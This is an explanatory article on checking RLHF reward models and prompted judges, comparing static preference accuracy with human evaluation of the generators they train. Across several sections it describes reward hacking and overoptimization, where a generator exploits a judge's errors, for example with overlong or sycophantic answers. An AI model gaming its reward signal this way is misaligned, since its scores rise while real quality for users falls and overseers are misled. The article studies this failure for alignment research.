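# Validating automated judges through human evaluation of the models they train

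## Judges, generators and two ways to check a judge

Developers first pre-train a language model to continue text, then fine-tune it towards answers that people find useful. The best-known way to fine-tune on people's preferences is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which came to wide attention with ChatGPT. Despite the name, an automated system gives most of the feedback during RLHF, because the model produces far too many answers for people to read.

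A judge is any reward model or prompted language model that scores or compares outputs. The model that learns from its feedback is the generator, which papers often call the policy. A judge only approximates human preference, and the generator learns from the judge's mistakes as readily as from its sound verdicts, so developers need a way to tell a good judge from a bad one. They can compare the judge's verdicts with recorded human preferences, which is quick, or train a generator on its feedback and ask people to evaluate the result, which is slow and expensive.

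### From a verdict to a training signal

Suppose a user asks how to keep fresh basil from wilting. The generator writes four answers, and the judge gives them scores of 2.0, 1.0, 0.4 and −0.7 (the numbers are invented). Developers can use these scores in three ways.

The simplest method is best-of-n, here with n = 4. The user gets the answer that scored 2.0, and the other three are discarded. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), describes this as reranking. It applies the judge when the generator is used and leaves the generator's weights unchanged. Developers who want a lasting change can fine-tune the generator on the highest-scoring answers, which is called rejection sampling.

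Direct preference optimization (DPO) needs a pair. The 2.0 answer becomes the "chosen" response and one of the others, say the 0.4 answer, becomes the "rejected" one. Once the judge has done this for thousands of prompts its work is over, and the generator trains on the stored pairs. For each pair, training reduces the loss

−log σ( β × [ log(π(chosen)/π₀(chosen)) − log(π(rejected)/π₀(rejected)) ] )

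where π is the probability that the generator gives to an answer, π₀ is the probability that the starting model gave to it, σ(z) = 1/(1+e^(−z)), and β is a constant that governs how far the generator may move. At the outset π and π₀ are equal, the bracket is zero and the loss is log 2, about 0.69. It falls as the generator comes to favour the chosen answer over the rejected one more strongly than the starting model did. The judge's actual numbers appear nowhere in the formula. Had the two basil answers scored 2.0 and 1.9, the pair would have been the same.

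In reinforcement learning the scores themselves matter, and the judge stays in the loop. The generator writes an answer, the judge scores it, and an algorithm such as proximal policy optimization (PPO) adjusts the weights so that high-scoring answers become more likely. Then the altered generator writes new answers and the cycle repeats. Developers do not usually maximise the raw score. They maximise

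average judge score − τ × KL divergence from the starting model

where the KL divergence measures, in nats, how far the generator's output distribution has moved, and τ sets the price of moving. If training has made the 2.0 basil answer 148 times as likely as it was at the start, the log of that ratio is 5 nats; at τ = 0.1 the penalty for this answer is 0.5, which leaves 1.5. Liu and colleagues give the reason for the penalty: without it, a generator can drift far from its starting point and exploit the judge's weaknesses.

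This objective has an exact solution, which shows how much a one-point difference in the judge's scores can change the generator. The optimal generator's probability for each answer is the starting model's probability multiplied by e^(score/τ), rescaled so that the probabilities add up to one. If the starting model was equally likely to write the basil answers that scored 2.0 and 1.0, the optimal generator writes the higher-scoring one about 7 times as often at τ = 0.5 and about 22,000 times as often at τ = 0.1. DPO is derived from the same objective, with β in place of τ.

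### Reward models and prompted judges

A trained reward model starts as a language model. Lambert (2026) describes the usual method in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook that shares its title with the survey. Developers add a small layer that turns the model's internal state at the end of the text into one number, then train on pairs that people have labelled. The loss for a pair is −log σ(chosen score − rejected score), so training raises the chosen score relative to the rejected one. Only differences between scores are meaningful, so adding ten to every score would leave each prediction unchanged.

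A prompted judge needs no such training. The developer gives an ordinary language model some instructions, the user's question and two answers. Lambert reprints a well-known example from MT-Bench, a benchmark for chat models. Its instructions are to weigh qualities such as helpfulness and accuracy, disregard the order and length of the answers, write a short explanation, and finish with a code for A, B or a tie. Training that uses such verdicts in place of human labels is called reinforcement learning from AI feedback.

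Reward models and prompted judges work very differently inside, but both can decide which of two answers is better. A reward model scores each answer, so the two scores can be compared, while a prompted judge outputs a verdict. Researchers can therefore run both on the same stored pairs and use either to build training pairs for a generator. In practice, the two sometimes need different test formats. Frick, Li and colleagues (2024), in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, scored 32 answers per prompt with reward models but had to create a separate pairwise task for prompted judges, which cannot easily compare 32 answers. Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025), in *RewardBench 2*, tried each prompted judge in two formats, choosing the best of four answers and rating each answer alone, and reported whichever worked better.

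Whether generative judges or reward models score higher depends on the test. Lambert writes that prompted and other generative judges tend to trail reward models on benchmarks, and the top of the table that Malik and colleagues published in 2025 fits that description. A reward model with 8 billion parameters led with 84.1, while Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 79.5. But on the human votes that Frick and colleagues collected, a prompted GPT-4o picked the human favourite 67.7% of the time, and the best trained reward model did so 66.6% of the time.

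### Checking a judge against stored preferences

Figures like these last two are what most people mean when they say that a judge is accurate. Someone assembles fixed preference data, a stored set of prompts and response pairs with a label for the better response in each. The judge runs over the set. Its static accuracy is the share of pairs on which it picks the labelled winner:

static accuracy = (pairs where the judge ranks the labelled winner higher) / (all pairs)

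*When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) calls this ranking accuracy and extends it to sets with several losing responses, where the judge must place the winner above all of them. The paper describes it as the primary metric for reward models in RLHF. It is popular largely because anyone with a budget can collect labels, while the true quality of an answer is unknown.

The typical instrument is RewardBench, which Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Evaluating Reward Models for Language Modeling*. Each item is a trio of prompt, chosen response and rejected response. The judge scores the two responses separately, and the item counts as a win if the chosen one scores higher, so random guessing gets 50%. The core of the benchmark has 2,985 trios in four sections:

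- Chat (358) has ordinary requests, with pairs that mostly come from models or ratings far apart in quality.
- Chat Hard (456) has trick questions and responses that look good but answer a slightly different prompt.
- Safety (740) rewards refusals of dangerous requests, and also rewards answers to harmless requests that merely contain alarming words.
- Reasoning (1,431) sets correct code against buggy code and reference solutions in mathematics against wrong ones.

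A fifth section, Prior Sets, holds test data from older preference collections and counts for half as much as each of the others. ArmoRM, the reward model that led the original leaderboard, scored 96.9 on Chat, 76.8 on Chat Hard, 92.2 on Safety, 97.3 on Reasoning and 74.3 on Prior Sets, for a weighted average of 89.0.

Its lower score on Prior Sets is not necessarily a failing. Lambert and colleagues note that accuracy on earlier human-preference test sets tends to reach a ceiling between 60 and 70% because the annotators disagreed with one another. For the core sections, they chose pairs with a checkable reason for the label, such as a bug or a false statement. Static accuracy is therefore hard to interpret without knowing where the labels came from. Two judges with static accuracies of 67% and 89% may differ less in quality than in the kind of data they were tested on.

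Later benchmarks made the task harder or moved it closer to real use. In most of RewardBench 2, by Malik and colleagues, a model must pick the one correct response out of four, which lowers the score for guessing to 25%. Leading models scored about 20 points lower on it than on the original. Frick and colleagues released Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE), which includes 16,038 pairs that members of the public labelled. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision*, an August 2026 overview of the field, still lists all three among its examples of how to evaluate a reward model.

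This check takes few resources, can be repeated, and is the same for everyone. A team can run it on a new judge without training a generator. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) treats as an open question whether the score is a good predictor of the quality of a generator trained with that judge.

### Checking a judge by the generator it trains

The alternative is downstream human evaluation, in which people rate the outputs of generators after training. To compare judges, a team trains one generator with each, keeping the starting model, prompts and training recipe the same. People then compare the generators' answers without knowing which judge was used to train each one. Frick and colleagues ran this experiment with nine reward models. They regard the quality of the resulting generator as the ultimate test of a reward model, but they also call the procedure prohibitively expensive.

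The raters usually vote on pairs. Much of this work follows Chatbot Arena, a public website where a visitor types any prompt and sees answers from two anonymous models. The visitor votes for one of them, for a tie, or for "both are bad", and learns the models' names only afterwards. In *Chatbot Arena*, Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) explain that they asked for comparisons because it is hard to hold a large crowd of strangers to one grading scale.

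Later data from the same site support them. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, followed 1.26 million votes on pairs of models that did not change between May 2023 and August 2024. For the same pair of models, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. In 2024, when most of the votes came in, the stronger model's share of the votes that picked a winner did not change. People's standards rose, but their choice between two given models held steady. Researchers who compared marks out of ten from different months could therefore mistake the change in standards for a change in the generators.

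A generator's win rate is the share of head-to-head comparisons in which raters vote for its output. A common convention counts a tie as half a win, so 55 wins, 10 ties and 35 losses give a win rate of 60%. This figure is enough to compare two generators, but nine generators form 36 pairings, and a generator's overall win rate then depends partly on which others it was compared with.

The Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952, puts all of them on one scale. It gives each generator a positive strength p and assumes that A beats B with probability p_A/(p_A + p_B). A computer finds the strengths that make the observed votes most probable. The Arena Score is a rescaled logarithm of strength, 400 × log₁₀(p) plus a constant, and substituting it into the formula shows what a gap of D points is worth:

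win rate = 1/(1 + 10^(−D/400))

| Gap in Arena Score | Expected win rate of the higher-rated generator |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50.0% |
| 10 | 51.4% |
| 25 | 53.6% |
| 50 | 57.1% |
| 100 | 64.0% |
| 200 | 76.0% |
| 400 | 90.9% |

Adding the same constant to every score doesn't change the predicted win rates, so a score of 1,200 is meaningful only in comparison with other scores from the same fit. When two scores are close, each additional point of difference adds about 0.14 percentage points to the win rate, so a 10-point lead yields only one to two extra wins per hundred votes.

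The model's main assumption is that one number per generator is enough. If A leads B by 50 points and B leads C by 50, this assumption implies that A beats C 64% of the time, whatever people ask about. Real generators can be strong on code and weak on poetry, so the formula gives an average over the prompts raters happened to bring.

The Bradley-Terry model also underlies the reward models described earlier, so the two kinds of score can be confused. A reward model's training loss applies the Bradley-Terry formula to two responses to one prompt, and the scores it learns to give are machine estimates. An Arena Score comes from applying the formula to two generators over many prompts, and it summarises what people chose.

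### Three questions that are easy to confuse

Studies of automated judges tend to run together three questions that need different evidence.

Training a generator with each judge and collecting enough human votes between the two will show whether judge A produces a better generator than judge B, for the starting model and training recipe used. This comparison does not require knowing the judges' static accuracy. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) makes the related point that the goal of RLHF is a good generator, and that reaching it often does not require a perfectly accurate reward model.

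Testing whether static accuracy predicts which judge will produce the better generator requires a good number of judges. With only two, the more accurate judge could easily produce the better generator by luck. The relevant measure is the correlation, across judges, between each judge's static accuracy and the human rating of its generator.

One check compares the training judge's own score of the generator with human ratings, so it may involve only one judge. Training aims to raise this score, so the score rises as training goes on, but people may not see the same improvement. When the score keeps rising and true quality no longer improves with it, the generator is in overoptimization.

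An answer to one of these questions is compatible with almost any answer to the others. Suppose judge A's score for its generator triples during training, but people prefer that generator to the starting model only 55% of the time. The score badly overstates the gain. But if people prefer judge B's generator to the same starting model at most 50% of the time, judge A is probably still the better choice.

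*R-Align* (2026) reports a real case in which a judge's static accuracy and its own scores during training both failed to reflect the quality of the generator it trained. The experiment compared two language models as judges, Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B, which had comparable static accuracy on RewardBench 2, PPE and a third benchmark. Each was used to train the same 8-billion-parameter generator under the same set-up, and each gave its generator steadily rising scores. The generator trained with Qwen3-14B kept improving on tests of general ability, science, code and instruction following, while the performance of the one trained with RRM-32B collapsed on those tests. Qwen3-14B was clearly the better judge to train with, although static accuracy did not predict this and RRM-32B's scores rose as its generator got worse. A comparison of two judges can't show how often static accuracy fails in this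 way. The generators were also evaluated only with automatic tests, so it is unknown how people would have rated them.

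## Why agreement with fixed data does not settle the matter

Static accuracy is an average over answers collected before training began. During training, the generator moves towards the answers the judge scores highest, which may be rare in the fixed data or absent from them. Two judges can therefore make the same number of mistakes on the fixed data and have very different effects on a generator, as the pair in *R-Align* did. A judge's effect depends heavily on which answers it gets wrong and how hard the developer optimises against it.

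### Training produces answers that the fixed data lack

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) uses answer length as an example. Suppose that the longer answer is always the better one in the fixed data. A reward model trained on these data can learn that longer is better at any length and still rank the held-out pairs correctly. The generator then learns to write longer answers, eventually passing the length at which extra text helps. No pair in the fixed data contains answers that long, so static accuracy does not reveal the problem. In other experiments, Gao and colleagues observed optimized generators writing very long answers where a short one would have been preferable.

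This problem is a case of distribution shift. Liu and colleagues explain that a reward model learns from one distribution of prompts and responses, while the optimized generator produces another. Good predictions on the training distribution do not guarantee good behaviour on the generator's distribution.

The mismatch can be large even before training starts. In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained five reward models on different mixtures of data, using ArmoRM as a gold judge, meaning a model whose scores stand in for human preference. One reward model learned only from the ready-made answers in UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset. It ranked 76.2% of UltraFeedback pairs correctly, but only 58.7% of pairs written by the generator it was about to train. Another, which learned only from that generator's own answers, scored 63.0% and 66.0%.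 A developer who compared the two on UltraFeedback would have picked the one that was worse on the answers it would have to score during training. Razin and colleagues found that reward models that were accurate on UltraFeedback but not on the generator's answers were poor teachers and tended to cause reward hacking, in which the reward model's score rises without a matching rise in true quality.

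### Selecting on a noisy score also selects noise

Even if the kind of answers never changed, an imperfect judge's scores would overstate the quality of answers optimized to score well. Goodhart's law holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. Its mildest form, regressional Goodhart, requires only random error in the score.

Suppose that the true quality of a generator's answers follows a standard normal distribution, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The judge's score is the true quality plus independent noise with the same distribution. The correlation between score and quality is then 1/√2, or 0.707, and the judge ranks a random pair correctly with probability

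static accuracy = 1/2 + arcsin(0.707)/π = 75%

A perfect judge choosing the best of 16 answers would pick one that is, on average, 1.77 standard deviations better than a typical answer. The noisy judge's pick is only 1.25 standard deviations better, although the judge gives it an average score of 2.50. Half of the apparent improvement is scoring error, because most winning answers are both better than typical and scored too high.

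Gao and colleagues give the general rule. With quality and noise both centred on zero,

expected quality, given a score of s = s × Var(quality) / (Var(quality) + Var(noise))

The rule holds exactly when quality and noise are both normally distributed, and approximately when the noise stays within narrow limits. In the example, the fraction is one half at every score.

Noise of this kind does little to undermine the static check, because a developer could still use the judge's static accuracy to predict how much best-of-n would gain. If the correlation between score and quality is ρ, the judge's accuracy is 1/2 + arcsin(ρ)/π, and best-of-n achieves a fraction ρ of the gain possible with a perfect judge. A judge with 65% accuracy would achieve 45% of that gain, one with 75% would achieve 71%, and one with 90% would achieve 95%. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* derives a curve from the same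 assumptions and compares it with actual reward models under best-of-n. Some of the models fall far from the curve, so random noise can't be their only fault.

### One bad answer in a thousand

Another problem arises if, in the same example, one answer in 1,000 is bad, with a true quality of −3, but the judge scores it above all the others. The answer might contain a phrase that the reward model learned to associate with good answers.

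Only 0.2% of random pairs contain such an answer. The judge gets nearly all of these pairs wrong, which lowers its static accuracy from 75% to about 74.85%. On a test set of 2,985 random pairs, the size of RewardBench's core set, chance alone moves the result by about 0.8 percentage points, so nobody would notice the drop.

Best-of-n differs because the bad answer wins whenever it is among the n candidates. The table gives the average true quality of the winner with and without bad answers. The KL divergence is ln n − (n − 1)/n, the formula Gao and colleagues use.

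| n | KL divergence (nats) | Chance that a bad answer wins | Quality, noise only | Quality, noise and bad answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.6 | 0.4% | 0.73 | 0.71 |
| 16 | 1.8 | 1.6% | 1.25 | 1.18 |
| 60 | 3.1 | 5.8% | 1.64 | 1.37 |
| 100 | 3.6 | 9.5% | 1.77 | 1.32 |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | 63.2% | 2.29 | −1.05 |

Up to n = 16, the flaw hardly matters. Quality peaks around n = 60, and by n = 1,000 the judge's pick is worse than an answer chosen at random.

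Reinforcement learning can go further. A generator that writes only the bad answer has a KL divergence of ln 1,000, or about 6.9 nats, from its starting point. At τ = 0.1 the KL penalty for this is 0.69 points, which is small if the judge overrates the answer by several points. A distance of 6.9 nats is not extreme, since Gao and colleagues ran best-of-n up to n = 60,000, which is about 10 nats.

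### Why noise alone does not explain a fall

When noise is the judge's only error, quality rises in every row of the table, though each further gain takes many more samples. The formula for expected quality implies this rise, because expected quality always increases with the score, but by a smaller amount. Gao and colleagues saw their gold judge's scores rise and then fall as they optimized against weaker reward models, a pattern that normally distributed or narrowly limited noise cannot produce. They think the main cause was extremal Goodhart, in which optimization pushes the generator toward unusual answers where the judge's score is a poor guide to quality.

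This argument depends on how the judge's errors are distributed. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, consider heavy-tailed errors, where the probability of an extreme value shrinks more slowly than any exponential. If the errors have much heavier tails than quality does, a very high score almost always comes from a large error on an answer of ordinary quality. As the developer raises the score required, the average quality of the answers that qualify falls back toward the average for all answers. If the errors are light-tailed and independent of quality, and quality has no upper limit, the average quality of qualifying answers can keep rising.

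Independent noise with heavy enough tails can thus make average quality peak and then fall. But it cannot push average quality below the starting point, because a better answer is still at least as likely to be selected as a worse one. The −1.05 in the table is possible only because the judge makes its largest errors on bad answers.

Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in two open reward models. One of them, Starling 7B-alpha, gave roughly normally distributed scores to 16,000 texts from a Llama chat model, which suggests light tails. The researchers conclude that the fall Gao and colleagues observed probably came from a dependence between error and quality, though they did not search every possible text and could not rule out heavy tails. Such dependence can do harm even when the judge's errors average zero at every level of quality. In one of their examples of this, the judge is exact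 for very good and very bad answers but noisy for middling ones. Strong selection then picks almost only middling answers whose errors raised their scores, and the average gain in quality shrinks to zero.

### Low average error does not guarantee low regret

Researchers measure the damage from an imperfect judge by its regret, which is the true quality of the best generator that training could have produced minus the true quality of the one that training with the judge did produce. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* compares only generators within the same KL divergence of the starting model, then divides the regret by the difference in true quality between the best and the worst of them. The result ranges from 0, if training with the judge produced the best of these generators, to 1, if it produced the worst.

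It would be convenient if a small average error on a data distribution implied a small regret. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, prove that it does not. They measure the judge's average squared error, ε², over answers from the starting generator. They also define a coverage coefficient C, which compares a better generator with the starting one:

C = the average, over the better generator's answers, of (its probability of the answer) / (the starting generator's probability of the answer)

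If the better generator always gives an answer that the starting one writes once in 1,000 attempts, C is 1,000. Huang and colleagues show that, for any method of using the judge, there are cases in which the regret is at least

1/4 × √(C × ε²)

A judge that is wrong by one point on that single rare answer, and exact on all others, has an average squared error of only 0.001. With C = 1,000, the formula still gives a regret of 0.25 points. This is a worst-case result, so a judge with a low average error can cause substantial regret but won't necessarily do so. Huang and colleagues also prove that best-of-n gets worse once n passes a critical threshold. They saw such a decline on GSM8K, a set of mathematics problems with checkable answers, where the share of correct answers rose and then fell as n increased.

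A guarantee in the other direction requires a condition on the data. Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues (2026), in *How to post-train on a surrogate*, prove that for training with a KL penalty

regret ≤ 1/(2τ) × coverage factor × variance of the judge's error

Regret here is measured on true quality minus the KL penalty, and the variance is taken over the labelled data. The coverage factor is the largest ratio of the probability a generator gives an answer to that answer's probability in the distribution the labelled data come from. The maximum is taken over all answers and over the generator that the judge would produce, the ideal generator and the ones in between. If the trained generator writes answers that could never occur in the labelled data, the factor is infinite and the guarantee places no limit on regret.

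The strength of the penalty for moving away from the starting generator, τ, also matters. Dandapanthula and colleagues analyse a case similar to the earlier example of one bad answer in a thousand. Suppose good answers are worth 0 and bad ones −1, while the judge gives 0 to good answers and +1 to bad ones. If the starting generator writes a bad answer once in 1,000 attempts, the judge's average squared error is just 0.004. At τ = 0.5, the optimal generator for this judge writes bad answers 0.7% of the time. At τ = 0.1, it writes them 96% of the time. The judge and its score on any fixed dataset are the same in both cases, so the static check can't show which training run will produce a generator that writes mostly bad answers.

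### Scores that are too close together

Static accuracy does not measure the size of the gap between two scores, which matters in reinforcement learning. Suppose a second judge gives each of the basil answers from the earlier example a hundredth of its original score. The order and the accuracy stay the same. But if the top two answers start out equally likely, then at τ = 0.1 the first judge's optimal generator writes the best answer about 22,000 times as often as the runner-up, while the second judge's writes it only 1.1 times as often.

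Multiplying the second judge's scores by 100 would solve this problem, and researchers commonly rescale scores before comparing judges. Rescaling does not help when a judge uses most of its range on answers that the generator never writes. A judge might give −100 to gibberish and between 0 and 0.03 to every sensible answer. It could rank all the answers correctly, yet a generator that writes only sensible answers would get almost no signal from it.

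Razin and colleagues measure this with reward variance, the variance of the judge's scores over the answers a generator currently gives to a prompt. It equals half the average squared difference between the scores of two such answers. Policy gradient methods such as PPO adjust each answer's probability according to its advantage, its score minus the average score of the generator's current answers. When the likely answers score about the same, their advantages are close to zero and the generator's weights barely change.

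One might hope that training would speed up after a slow start. Razin and colleagues prove that it can't do so quickly. The minimum time needed to raise expected quality by a fixed amount grows in proportion to

(reward variance)^(−1/3)

so cutting the variance by a factor of 1,000 makes this minimum ten times as long. The result holds whatever the judge's accuracy.

They tested the idea by training Pythia-2.8B, a small open language model, with seven different judges: the five reward models described earlier, ArmoRM itself, and a version of ArmoRM altered to squeeze the scores together while keeping every ranking. Since ArmoRM defined true quality in this experiment, the last two judges were 100% accurate. The squeezed version had a reward variance of 0.111, against 0.314 to 0.630 for the five trained reward models, and quality rose much more slowly with it than with less accurate judges.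 For the first couple of passes through the prompts, training with one of the imperfect reward models raised ArmoRM's score faster than training with ArmoRM itself.

After one pass, the gain in quality had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance and −0.28 with accuracy on the generator's own answers. These figures cover only six judges, since they exclude ArmoRM, and Razin and colleagues built one of the six to have low variance, so they illustrate the mechanism better than they measure its usual strength. The advantage of high variance is also mostly speed. In longer runs with the imperfect judges, quality levelled off sooner and could decline.

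Because reward variance depends on the generator's answers, the best judge can differ from one generator to another. A judge might clearly separate a weak model's clumsy answers but give nearly identical scores to a strong model's polished ones. Razin and colleagues prove that one judge can train one family of generators quickly and another arbitrarily slowly, while a second judge does the reverse. They also trained several Pythia and Llama 3.2 models with four public reward models, whose RewardBench scores ranged from 65.4 to 90.9. Which judge produced the largest gain depended on the generator. RM-Gemma-2B, which scored lowest on RewardBench, had the highest reward variance for every generator. Training with it produced the largest rise in the scores the judge itself gave, but it was too inaccurate for the quality of the answers to rise as much. A leaderboard's single ranking of judges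 therefore cannot be right for all of these generators.

The proofs about faster and slower judges assume exact gradients and a simplified generator with a separate adjustable number for each possible answer. They also apply only to policy gradient methods. Best-of-n uses only the order of the scores, and Razin and colleagues show that a perfectly accurate judge is always optimal for that method. DPO likewise uses only which answer won, so the argument does not carry over to it directly.

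### How a judge with modest accuracy can train well

Low static accuracy is no more conclusive than high accuracy. The noisy judge in the worked example gets a quarter of all pairs wrong, yet training with it still achieves 71% of the possible gain. Razin and colleagues construct a more extreme case, a judge that scores one excellent answer far above all the others and gets every other pair wrong. With 1,000 possible answers, its accuracy is 0.2%. The generator still learns the excellent answer quickly, provided it had a reasonable chance of writing it at the start.

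Some of a judge's mistakes can even help training. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* examines what happens when a generator is much more likely to write a mediocre answer than an excellent one. Suppose the excellent answer has a quality of 1 and a starting probability of 0.1%, the mediocre one has a quality of 0.8 and a probability of 10%, and everything else has a quality of −1. In a simple model of policy gradient training, the push on each answer is its probability times its advantage. With a perfectly accurate judge, the push on the mediocre answer is about 89 times as large as the push on the excellent one. Training moves the generator toward the mediocre answer, and it may stay there for a very long time. If the judge wrongly gives the mediocre answer −1, that answer's advantage is slightly negative, and training moves the generator toward the excellent answer instead.

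Other mistakes make little difference. An answer that scores below the generator's current average usually loses probability, so an error in how far below it scores seldom matters. Errors on very improbable answers also have little effect over a limited period of training, because the push training gives an answer is proportional to its probability.

This last point qualifies the example of the bad answer in a thousand. The generator that writes bad answers 96% of the time is the result of complete optimization, and a developer who stops early may never get near it. But the proof in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* covers only extremely rare answers, and the required rarity grows exponentially with training time. For one short run, with convenient values for the theorem's constants, the errors would have to be confined to answers with a combined probability of about one in two million. The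 condition is sufficient but not necessary, so more common errors could also be harmless, though one in 1,000 is well outside the guarantee. Best-of-1,000 offers no such protection, because it draws 1,000 answers at once and picks the one with the highest score.

### Could better test sets repair the check?

Someone who trusts static accuracy could accept all of this and still blame particular test sets, and there is evidence for that view. *Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (2025) compares two benchmarks across 17 reward models, each used to train the same generator on multilingual prompts. Accuracy on one benchmark explained less than 10% of the variation in the generators' performance, while accuracy on the other, which tests cultural awareness, explained more than 60%. Accuracy on a test set that resembles the intended use can evidently predict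 performance much better than accuracy on one that does not.

More responses per prompt should also help, because a larger group is more likely to include the unusual answers that optimization finds. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* reports that, for a fixed total number of responses, adding responses per prompt generally improved the prediction of regret more than adding prompts did. When the budget for human comparisons was fixed instead, the benefit soon faded for best-of-n and was not significant for PPO. Even larger groups will usually miss rare errors. If one answer in a thousand is bad, 0.4% of prompts would include a bad answer with four responses per prompt, and 3.2% would with 32.

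A developer can also look at a judge's accuracy in its weakest domain, so that strength in chat does not hide weakness in mathematics. This catches faults concentrated in one domain, but it would miss a flaw that affects one answer in 1,000 everywhere, because that flaw would lower each domain's accuracy by the same negligible amount.

Another option is to count only the mistakes that are likely to matter. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* proposes a version of static accuracy that does not count a wrong ranking as a mistake if the losing answers all score below the generator's average. This version usually predicted the results of training better than ordinary accuracy did, although the correlations stayed below 0.4. The developer has to sample from the generator to calculate it, so a judge no longer has a single score that applies to every generator.

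Dandapanthula and colleagues take this furthest by asking which answers people should label to correct a judge before training. In an example using their simplified model, 100 different bad answers share a starting probability of one in 1,000, and each label corrects the judge's score for only one answer. Even after people label 71,000 ordinary samples from the starting generator, there is a 95% chance that the trained generator will write uncorrected bad answers at least 73% of the time at τ = 0.1. About 1,500 labels are enough if the samples come from what they call the envelope, a distribution that starts from a generator already optimized against the judge and gives extra weight to its less likely answers.

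In experiments on clinical notes and on sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, correcting the judge with envelope samples reduced reward hacking, while correcting it with ordinary samples did not. The supporting theory assumes that true quality and the corrected judge both stay close to the original judge, which developers usually can't verify. Developers must also optimize a generator against the judge and pay people to label the generator's answers, which cancels much of the savings that made static accuracy attractive.

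## Experiments in which another model stands in for people

To test whether static accuracy predicts the results of training, researchers need to train generators with many different judges and measure the quality of each generator. They often use another model to measure quality instead of paying people. Much of the evidence against static accuracy comes from these experiments, which rely on the same sort of automated judge whose reliability is in question.

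### How the simulation works

Gao and colleagues set the pattern for these experiments in 2022. They chose one reward model as the gold judge and treated its scores as the truth about each answer. The gold judge labeled a large set of responses in place of human annotators, and the researchers trained weaker judges on those labels. Each weaker judge then provided the feedback to train a generator, and the gold judge scored the generator's answers in place of human raters.

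With a model in place of human raters, researchers can score a generator at every stage of its training and repeat the experiment with a different judge. The best-of-n part of the main experiment in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* required about 35 million sampled and scored answers, far more than any team of raters could handle. A gold judge that always gives the same answer the same score also removes the limit that annotator disagreement places on static accuracy. Because one model supplies both the labels and the final ratings, researchers can't attribute a bad result to annotators and raters having different preferences.

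This design let Gao and colleagues observe overoptimization directly, but the results are only as good as the grading model. *The Accuracy Paradox in RLHF* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) reported that moderately accurate reward models trained better generators than the most accurate ones did. The generators were small T5 language models, and the reward models judged the relevance, factuality and completeness of long answers to questions. Training the reward models for between 2 and 5,730 steps produced accuracies from 44% to 77%.

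Three other reward models, one for each quality, then graded the generators. These graders were 69.6% accurate on relevance, 77.8% on factuality and 70.9% on completeness, while the best judges being tested reached about 69%, 77% and 70%. A grader that makes about as many errors as the judges can't reliably show which of two good judges trained the better generator. The experiment by Chen and colleagues is therefore weak evidence for the paradox, though the paradox may still be real, since Razin and colleagues found a reason why less accurate judges sometimes train generators faster.

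### Ten judges made by flipping labels

*Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* describes a more systematic test with ten judges, all trained from Llama-3-instruct-8B on the same mixture of about 105,000 preference pairs. The researchers reversed a different share of the labels for each judge so that they would disagree with one another to different degrees.

Each of the ten took a turn as the gold judge while the other nine served as imperfect judges, which made 90 pairings. For each pairing, the researchers measured how often the imperfect judge agreed with the gold judge on response pairs from RewardBench. They also optimized a generator against the imperfect judge, using either PPO or best-of-n with n = 1,280, and calculated

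normalised drop ratio = (quality with the imperfect judge − starting quality) / (quality with the gold judge − starting quality)

where quality is the average score from the gold judge. Suppose the starting generator averages 1.0, a generator trained directly on the gold judge's feedback averages 3.0, and one trained with the imperfect judge averages 2.2. The ratio is 1.2/2.0, or 0.6. Despite the name, higher is better. A ratio of 1 means that the imperfect judge worked as well as the gold judge, and a negative ratio means that the generator ended up worse than it started. The ratio serves as a practical substitute for regret, which researchers can't calculate without knowing the best generator that training could have produced.

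The table shows how closely static accuracy tracked this ratio.

| Measure | Best-of-n | PPO |
|---|---|---|
| Spearman correlation | 0.75 | 0.61 |
| Kendall correlation | 0.66 | 0.47 |
| Mean reciprocal rank of the most accurate judge | 0.63 | 0.52 |

The Spearman correlation compares two rankings, and equals 1 when they are identical and 0 when they are unrelated. If there are no ties, a Kendall correlation of 0.66 means that the more accurate of two judges gives the better result about 83% of the time, and 0.47 means about 73%. The last row covers a developer who always picks the most accurate judge. The score is 1 if that judge gives the best generator, 1/2 if it gives the second best, 1/3 for the third, and so on. A random pick from nine judges would average 0.31, so choosing by static accuracy helps, but it often misses the best judge.

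The PPO figures are less certain than they look. The main experiment used no KL penalty and gave a Spearman correlation of 0.61. When the researchers later compared several penalties with the same reward models, the correlation with no penalty was 0.48, and the paper does not explain the difference. A penalty of 0.05 made the whole ranking more predictable, raising the correlation to 0.67, but the mean reciprocal rank fell from 0.52 to 0.40, meaning the most accurate judge was less likely to be the best one.

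The researchers also tried to improve the test set by increasing the number of responses per prompt from two to five. This raised the Spearman correlation from 0.635 to 0.656 for best-of-n and from 0.642 to 0.671 for PPO. Both gains are smaller than the variation between test sets with two responses per prompt, which was about 0.04. With five responses, that variation fell to less than 0.02, so a developer with only one test set would get a more dependable estimate of the correlation, though the correlation itself remains imperfect. With still more responses, the correlation moved closer to an upper limit but did not reach it.

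The human annotators in this part of the work were also simulated. To estimate the effort of labeling extra responses, the researchers used the Bradley-Terry model to generate noisy choices from the gold judge's scores, then counted the comparisons a sorting procedure required. The finding that extra responses soon stop being worth the effort therefore depends on the assumption that people's errors follow that model.

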